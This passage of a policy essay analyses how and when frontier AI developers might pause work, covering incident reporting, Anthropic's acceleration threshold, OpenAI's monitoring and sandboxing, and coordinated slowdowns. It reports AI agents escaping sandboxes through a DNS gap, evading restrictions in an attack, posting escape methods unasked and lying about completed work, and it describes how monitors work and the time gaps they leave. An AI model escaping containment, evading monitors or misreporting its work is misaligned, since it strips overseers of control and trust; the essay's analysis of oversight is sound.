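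Direct tests of a capability can also miss a danger, especially if a model performs below its real ability. Developers can misread weak evidence too. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued, based partly on a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence.

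Staff surveys can produce false alarms too. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, experienced software developers believed that AI was making them faster, but their tasks took 19 percent longer, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report*.

### Incidents and near misses

An incident trigger relies on something that has already happened, so there is less to forecast. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event:

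- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to produce such behaviour

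A catastrophic risk here is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

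The developer has only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, when a critical safety incident puts people in imminent danger of being killed or seriously injured. This rule applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred. It also leaves out purely economic harm, so the deadline might not apply to a swarm that was about to seize much of the internet.

The July attack on Hugging Face fits the definitions poorly. It injured nobody and did little damage, so only the deception category could apply. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions, but lawyers could argue over whether they deceived the company and how much the episode raised the risk of catastrophe. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a state agency for advice on extending the reporting duty to a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those recently reported (State of California's *Executive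 Order N-9-26*).

A narrower definition would exclude near misses, but a wider one would bring more false alarms. If developers had to report every instruction an agent broke, a serious case could get lost among trivial ones. The developer must also notice the event and understand it, which OpenAI failed to do when an agent broke its limits in May. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, which draws on walkthroughs of real types of incident, concludes that even a carefully designed rule fails if its definitions are unclear or the decision-maker lacks the data.

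### Expert judgement

Experts can weigh evidence that no test captures. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety released a statement about the severe risks of the company's work. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed it, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatures show that many accomplished people are worried, but they don't provide a probability that a government could act on, and most signatories of such statements have not seen the companies' unpublished data.

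Experts also fail to foresee some developments. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected AI research to accelerate substantially, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The 2022 forecasting tournament showed that forecasts also depend on which experts are asked.

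Someone also has to decide whether to act on the experts' opinion. The Oman Observer opinion article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* proposes that a council send a weekly risk assessment to one senior White House official, who could order more testing or convene an emergency response. This would make it clear who had failed to act on a warning, but the official would still have to judge how much agreement among the experts was enough.

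### The pace of progress at Anthropic

A rate-of-progress trigger is met when models improve unusually fast, regardless of what any single model can do. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, with less and less human input. If each generation arrives sooner than the last, there is less time to test it and develop safeguards.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold of this kind. It applies if the company comes to "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a model would also meet the threshold if it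 could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost.

Readers of an earlier version of the policy could not tell whether it meant doubling overall progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic rewrote it. The difference is large. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through it in two steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If both normally contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double.
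2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power is fixed, tripling the output takes 3², or nine, times as much labour.

With other plausible assumptions, Cotra's estimate ranges from four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now because the easiest discoveries are made first. A trigger tied to doubled productivity would therefore have gone off much earlier.

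On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner notes that the company did not specify which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its stated reason for not waiting was that much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished.

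METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out between the two filings, after eleven weeks' work at the company. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the benchmarks alone cannot show whether the speed-up is above or below 2.

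METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. If that share applied to the 1.9 estimate, AI would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). This is enough for Anthropic's threshold, which requires AI to explain only a substantial part of the doubling, but it would fall short if AI had to double the pace by itself.

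METR's baseline is also a problem, because it is the average pace of progress over 19 months, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, METR's comparison overstates the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, nevertheless concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers accelerate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since methods for faster AI research could make the danger worse if they spread, but it is also commercially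 convenient. Giving a regulator the full evidence in confidence would address the concern about spreading these methods without leaving the public to rely entirely on Anthropic and METR.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on wording. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it added that it seemed plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it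 had not.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself, reporting in October that it had seen no significant acceleration even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. It attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

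Both findings could be right, because the companies may use AI differently and they measure progress with different indexes. METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. DeepMind's position may also be changing. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

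Anthropic's declaration did not oblige it to stop anything. Reaching the threshold commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These goals include recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him attributing the delay to a higher standard for security and alignment.

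### A sample trigger clause

A law or an agreement could tie the finding more closely to a response. The illustrative clause below has two stages, so that weaker evidence leads to a milder response. It uses the baseline from Anthropic's policy.

1. **Evidence.** Stage one begins when the developer or its embedded evaluator finds it plausible that progress has reached twice the baseline pace, or will within six months, and that AI explains a substantial part of the increase. Stage two requires a finding that this is likely.
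2. **Decision-maker.** The developer reports a stage-one finding to the regulator within seven days and gives the regulator and the evaluator all its data and forecasts, unredacted. When the evaluator reports that stage two may apply, a named official decides within 14 days. If the developer itself declares the threshold met, stage two begins at once.
3. **Time limit.** In stage two, the developer may not start pretraining a more capable model for 60 days. The official may extend this once, by another 60 days, and must publish the reasons.
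4. **Review.** The evaluator reassesses the evidence after 30 days. The developer may challenge the decision in court at any time.
5. **Lifting.** The hold ends early if the evaluator confirms that security and monitoring meet standards published in advance, or finds that the pace was below the threshold after all.

Under this clause, Anthropic's private assessment would have triggered stage one in August, at least ten weeks before the public declaration. The regulator would have seen the sentence that the public version left out. A one-stage rule that stopped training on a plausible finding would also have taken effect in August, when both Anthropic and METR thought the catastrophic risk was low.

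Stage two is less clear-cut, because METR's report of 5 November might have justified it, but the official would have had to resolve the problem with the baseline. Anthropic's declaration would have made that unnecessary. The hold would have run from 10 November to 9 January 2027, close to the delay Anthropic chose for itself, but the company would not have decided alone when it ended. The condition for lifting the hold concerns safeguards because the pace of progress might never fall back below the threshold.

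The test also exposes two weaknesses. Anthropic might not have declared the threshold met if doing so would have automatically stopped its next training run, so the clause depends on an evaluator with enough access to reach the same finding independently. Google DeepMind would not have entered even stage one based on its October figures, so it could have trained its next model while Anthropic waited.

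## What one developer can do alone

A developer can slow or stop its own work without waiting for a law, a court or a rival. It also tends to see signs of danger first, because most of them appear in its own training runs and tests. But it controls only its own models, and it bears the losses from a delay, which its competitors may not share. Anthropic and OpenAI tried several measures of this kind in 2026.

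### Monitoring and containment

Monitoring shortens the time in which a misbehaving model can act unnoticed. In July that time was about a week. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system that the company built afterwards:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces.
2. The detectors pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which search the model's actions and reasoning for unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
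3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light.
4. If a critical security boundary seems to be at stake, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Otherwise they are supposed to pause the activity.

Agents could therefore still have about an hour to act, which is a long time for a group of 1,200. The monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored, so a developer that spends $1 billion on running those models would pay about $200 million more. If the monitoring removed 5 percent of the risk of the $500 billion botnet, it would be worth the money at any p above 0.8 percent.

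Containment limits what a model can reach. Developers run untrusted agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that usually has no internet access. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got out of one during training on a search task. OpenAI had routed the agent's traffic to a stored copy of the web, but the agent could still reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. The agent used a gap in the filtering to send questions to a public chatbot.

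OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026). The escape was the first the company had reported since it strengthened its sandboxes in August. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) adds that the research firm Transluce found signs of an OpenAI agent trying to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the same weekend. OpenAI had not commented on that claim, so its report may not cover everything that went wrong.

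OpenAI then had its strongest models attack its defences. According to the company's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. This is a sensible use of a dangerous model, but it works only if the testers find each gap before an agent in training does. A model that has learned to behave differently when tested might also leave some gaps unreported.

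### Protecting the weights

Neither monitoring nor containment helps once someone else has a copy of the weights. A thief can train away the model's refusals, and the developer cannot switch off the stolen copy. Developers therefore limit how many people can reach the weights, require two people to approve access and cap how fast data can leave the servers. The weights of a frontier model are very large, so a cap slows copying and gives security staff time to notice.

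Anthropic introduced measures of this kind in May 2025. It designed them mainly to stop criminals and other attackers without a state's resources, and the standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company. This is a serious gap, because states are the thieves most able to use a stolen frontier model. Weight security also has no effect on a model that misbehaves on the developer's own machines.

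### Access for selected users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and declined to release it to the public. Instead it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million of free use.

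Restricting access to a model reduces misuse while letting defenders benefit, but each added partner gives outsiders another possible route to it. Within weeks of Mythos's restricted release, Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access to it through a supplier's systems.

The restriction also did not affect what the model did in the laboratory. In one test, researchers told an early version to try to escape from a sandbox and send a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked.

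The head start may also be short. On 7 August, four months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

### Internal use and the staff dispute

A developer can go further and restrict a model to its own staff. Customers then cannot misuse it, and rivals cannot train their models on its answers. The model could still be stolen or misbehave, and an unreleased model led the July attack.

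Internal use can be riskier than release in some respects. Staff may connect a lightly safeguarded model to the company's code and computers. They may also use it to build its successor, which speeds up progress while outsiders know little about the model. Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls, according to Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. It will also try a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

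Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

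OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic is right about internal use, so withholding a model from release is not a complete solution. If a model is too hard to control for public release, giving it access to the company's research systems needs at least as much justification as releasing it would.

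Outsiders cannot judge how serious the problem is without the test results. The employees have seen more than most experts who sign public statements, but they disagree among themselves. There is also a wider disagreement about control. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority to superintelligent systems safely instead of fighting to keep it. Others strongly contest this, and Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. Staff who expect a safe handover may see less reason to hold back a model that is hard to control.

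### Delaying release

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The news came a day before the company's annual developer conference (AFP, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*).

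Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the cancellation to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was more capable than its predecessors, but it was more often dishonest than the previous one about what it had or had not done. It was also worse at asking permission before continuing tasks, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to focus on the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable. The cancellation kept one unreliable model from customers but did not commit the company to slower progress.

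Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect harmful requests, fell short of the standard it thought more capable models needed. Better classifiers can fix that problem, but would not have helped with GPT-6.1 Astra, where the problem was the model's own conduct.

Delaying a release protects the public from a model's faults and from people who would misuse it. But the weights still exist, so during the delay they could be stolen, or the model could misbehave inside the company.

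### Delaying training

If a developer does not train a model, nobody can steal it, misuse it or lose control of it. Delaying training therefore protects against more dangers than any other step a developer can take alone, although it affects only future models and protects only while the delay lasts.

OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. While the largest planned run stayed on hold, OpenAI used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. A significant number of other Astra workloads also stayed paused until OpenAI could move them into more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

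The second pause, after the September escape, was broader. OpenAI stopped the affected run, and then all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It announced the pause on 25 September and said on 23 October that training had resumed, with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some work may have restarted before the October announcement.

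The two conditions OpenAI had set for ending the pause were to confirm that the gap in its network controls was closed and to carry out further red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Both conditions concerned containment, so OpenAI did not have to show that its models had become less inclined to break out.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the start of pretraining from November to January. No such incident prompted the delay. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes him as saying that the time was primarily for improving weight security and the model's alignment. The pause in general release was a separate decision, though some news reports described the pretraining delay as a six-week delay in releasing a finished model.

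The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). These transfers may matter more than the six-week delay. Researchers can keep improving their methods while a pretraining run is on hold, so the January run could produce a better model than the November run would have. Moving people from model-building to safety work makes that less likely, so the delay removes a larger share of the risk.

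Delaying before pretraining also lets Anthropic finish protecting its servers before there are new weights to steal. The weak point is that Anthropic, which is paying for the delay, also decides when to end it. Amodei said the delay could continue if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January.

### What the safety frameworks require

The developers' safety frameworks could in principle remove some of that discretion. The three below have all included some form of promise to hold back, but all have also let the developer take rivals' actions into account.

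| Framework | When the company should hold back | What a rival's conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 (February 2026) | It delays development if its leaders believe both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | The promise to delay no longer applies if Anthropic loses the lead |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | A "High" capability requires safeguards before release; at "Critical", development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, after announcing the change and judging that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk |
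| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | At a critical capability level, release requires an approved safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable); so does large-scale internal use of some models that could speed up AI research | Google DeepMind may make its adoption of the measures depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. When it dropped that promise in 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping would help nobody while competitors continued.

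Such clauses are reasonable because one company's restraint removes little of the risk if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model. But when several companies have them, the first to go ahead gives the others a reason to follow. OpenAI's version has some protection against this, since it requires a public announcement and safeguards that remain stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's promise depends on a judgement about who is leading, which outsiders can't easily check when the strongest models are secret.

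OpenAI's conduct in August shows that even a firm-sounding clause leaves a developer a lot of discretion. Despite the evidence about Astra's hacking abilities, the company stopped only some work and continued the rest under stricter controls. It could argue that those controls satisfied the framework, and it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

California's SB 53 gives developers' promises some legal force. The largest developers must publish a framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers can change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The penalties make breaking a promise riskier than making a vague one, so a cautious company lawyer might advise against any firm commitment to stop.

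### Money, staff and computing contracts

A developer that delays its work can lose customers, who can often switch to a rival's model with little effort. Delaying a release reduces revenue immediately, while delaying a training run reduces it later, when the next product is late. OpenAI said that its August security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not publish a figure for lost sales.

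Developers often reserve computing capacity far in advance and pay for it whether or not they use it. If a company pays $1 billion a month for a training cluster, leaving it completely idle for six weeks would waste about $1.4 billion. The loss would usually be smaller because the company can use some of the chips to serve customers or run safety experiments. The company could still face pressure to restart training if it had counted on the next model's revenue to pay for the computing contracts.

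A company that stops building the most capable models may lose researchers who want to work on them, but it may lose others if it continues. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before its delay, and that some of them argued the company had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

Despite these costs, Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

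The rise shows that a voluntary delay need not frighten shareholders, but it is weak evidence that they welcomed this one. Investors may have inferred that the next model was very powerful, or expected the delay to reduce the chance of harsher regulation. Unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption had also circulated over the weekend. Investors might react quite differently to a year without a new model than to a six-week delay.

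### Directors and disclosure

Directors of an ordinary US company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, but this rarely prevents them from delaying a product. Courts seldom overturn an informed decision that directors make in good faith. A board can reasonably conclude that releasing a dangerous model would bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Directors would face more legal difficulty if they openly gave up profit to help outsiders, with no benefit to the company. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an ordinary company in this sense.

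Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The law protects the directors' decision if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and choose a balance that a person of sound judgement could approve.

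Public-benefit status therefore makes a pause easier to defend, but it doesn't oblige a company to pause. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, not the people a release might harm, and at a listed company they need at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. OpenAI accepted tighter terms when it restructured in 2025. Under its agreement with Delaware's attorney general, directors deciding safety and security matters may consider only the company's mission, and a safety committee can halt a release.

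Directors can also be sued for too little caution. After the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's board for failing to oversee safety. The case settled for $237.5 million. An AI company's board could face a similar claim if it had no system for hearing about dangerous models, especially if staff had warned of the danger.

Under US law, a public company may not mislead investors by leaving out facts they need to understand its other statements, though it does not have to announce every delay immediately. Praising a forthcoming model while concealing that its training had stopped could break that rule. Employees who know of an important unannounced delay must not trade on it. The rules for a prospectus are stricter, because the company can be liable for a misleading omission even if it did not intend to deceive anyone. A developer considering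 a pause shortly before a share sale therefore has good reason to disclose that it might pause.

### Whether rivals follow

The main argument against a lone pause is that a less careful developer will take the lead. If three developers contribute equally to the botnet risk and only one delays, the $5 billion delay removes about 7 percent of the risk instead of 20 percent, and the break-even p rises from 5 to 15 percent. If the other two then take less care so they can get ahead, the delay might achieve nothing or even do harm.

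Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, saw another reason to continue quickly. He wrote that society will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents in real time, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). The argument also depends on the AI being aligned, since a model that attacks other companies during training is poorly suited to defending them. And defenders don't always need a general release, because a developer can give them restricted access, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

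Amodei (2026) replies to the objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that a leading company can get its rivals to adopt responsible practices too. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In recruiting, he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few candidates have told them, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect, and published safety research helps everyone who adopts it.

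He concedes that this strategy involves a tension, because a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but staying ahead accelerates the whole field. He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the approach and that the company has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Critics can cite the same record to argue that Anthropic's success helped create the race it now wants to slow.

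The recruitment argument is most convincing for practices whose drawbacks are small compared with the goodwill they bring, such as publishing safety research or admitting outside evaluators. A long pause is different because a rival gains by not copying it. The events of 2026 don't settle whether delays spread in the same way. OpenAI's two pauses followed its own security failures. Anthropic's pause came later and without an incident. OpenAI's example may have made it easier, but Amodei gave other reasons. Within hours of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed common limits on how capable AI should become.

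Even Amodei wants governments to help set the pace, rather than relying on example alone. He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. OpenAI likewise sees limits to acting alone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argued that developers need shared rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind.

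## What developers can agree among themselves

A developer that will not slow down alone may still do so if its rivals slow down too. If three developers contribute equally to the botnet risk and all of them delay, they remove 20 percent of it, compared with 7 percent if only one delays. The total cost also triples, from $5 billion to $15 billion, so the break-even p is still 15 percent. The main advantage of a joint delay is that no participant can use another's delay to overtake it.

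### Why each company waits for the other

The table shows the choice for two companies, A and B. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented and include each company's share of the danger as well as its profits.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if both slow down, but a company that slows alone gets nothing. If A thinks B will slow with probability q, slowing is worth 4q to A and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so slowing is better for A only if q is above two-thirds. Two companies that both want a slowdown can therefore end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will slow.

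Verification reduces how much the companies need to trust each other. If inspectors would reveal a breach within weeks, a company that had slowed could speed up again before it fell far behind. Slowing alone might then be worth 1 instead of 0, and racing alone 2 instead of 3, so A would slow if q were above one-third. If a company that broke the agreement also paid a penalty worth more than 1 point, A would do better to slow whatever it expected B to do. Without verification, a penalty would achieve little because nobody would know which company had broken the agreement.

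If the prize for racing alone were raised to 5 points, each company would do better by racing no matter what the other did. Trust would then not be enough, and only inspection and penalties could keep the agreement in force.

In an essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* This commits Anthropic to little while nobody can verify a pause. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the missing technical and governance tools. An open letter in 2023 had instead called on every developer to pause for six months,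 and none did, although tens of thousands of people signed it.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed design in 2023. Their "coordinated pausing" scheme has five steps, which Felstead (2025) sets out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
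3. Other developers hear of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Each developer resumes work only after it reaches certain safety thresholds.

The third step lets a developer act on a bad test result without losing its lead to rivals. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work after finding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Under this scheme, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have had to pause work on any similar model too.

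The same step could cause disputes between companies, because someone has to decide which models are similar. A developer that is behind might welcome a pause that holds back the leaders, and a leader might test less thoroughly to avoid a pause. The scheme also responds to what a model can do, so it could miss a model with familiar abilities that has begun to misbehave.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

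In September 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Training would continue, but each company would take adequate time to align and safeguard its models, and outside evaluators would confirm it had done so.

He accepted that China limits how much American companies can slow down. If they slowed by more than their lead over Chinese developers, he wrote, the Chinese projects would pull ahead. In the table's terms, China's developers are a third player that the agreement does not bind. If the lead is a matter of months, the American companies could slow by no more than that in total.

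Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, replied about an hour later that "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman agreed that afternoon. In the evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, the proposal was just another attempt to get rules that suited them.

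None of the replies committed anyone to a particular delay, and the companies still had to agree on what "slow" meant. They also disagreed about the government's role. Amodei wanted the government to mediate the discussions or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. A few days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

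### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.) The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

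1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
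4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text, about a page long, creates no new regulatory requirements but leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", and Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

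None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The outside auditor provides some verification but reports to the company's own board, so a rival deciding whether it is safe to slow down would learn little from the audit. Breaking the accord carries no penalty of its own, though a company that falsely told customers it was following the accord might face a claim for deceiving them.

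The fourth layer adds little for OpenAI, because its safety committee can already halt a release under the company's agreement with Delaware. The accord may still be useful for companies that had weaker arrangements before it.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's embedded evaluators would see more than an ordinary auditor. They would examine training processes as well as finished models, check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

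An evaluator who followed several teams at OpenAI might have connected the agent that broke its limits in late May with the related security problem in early July.

In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and called on governments to require them elsewhere. METR's November study of the company's acceleration gives some idea of what close access can produce, although Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence before publication.

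Who receives the full findings therefore matters as much as what the evaluators see. If evaluators report only to management, the company can quietly ignore the findings, but if they can also tell a regulator, the regulator may be able to act. Rivals need much less information. For a joint slowdown, an evaluator might only need to confirm that a company had not started a certain training run, without revealing anything about its methods.

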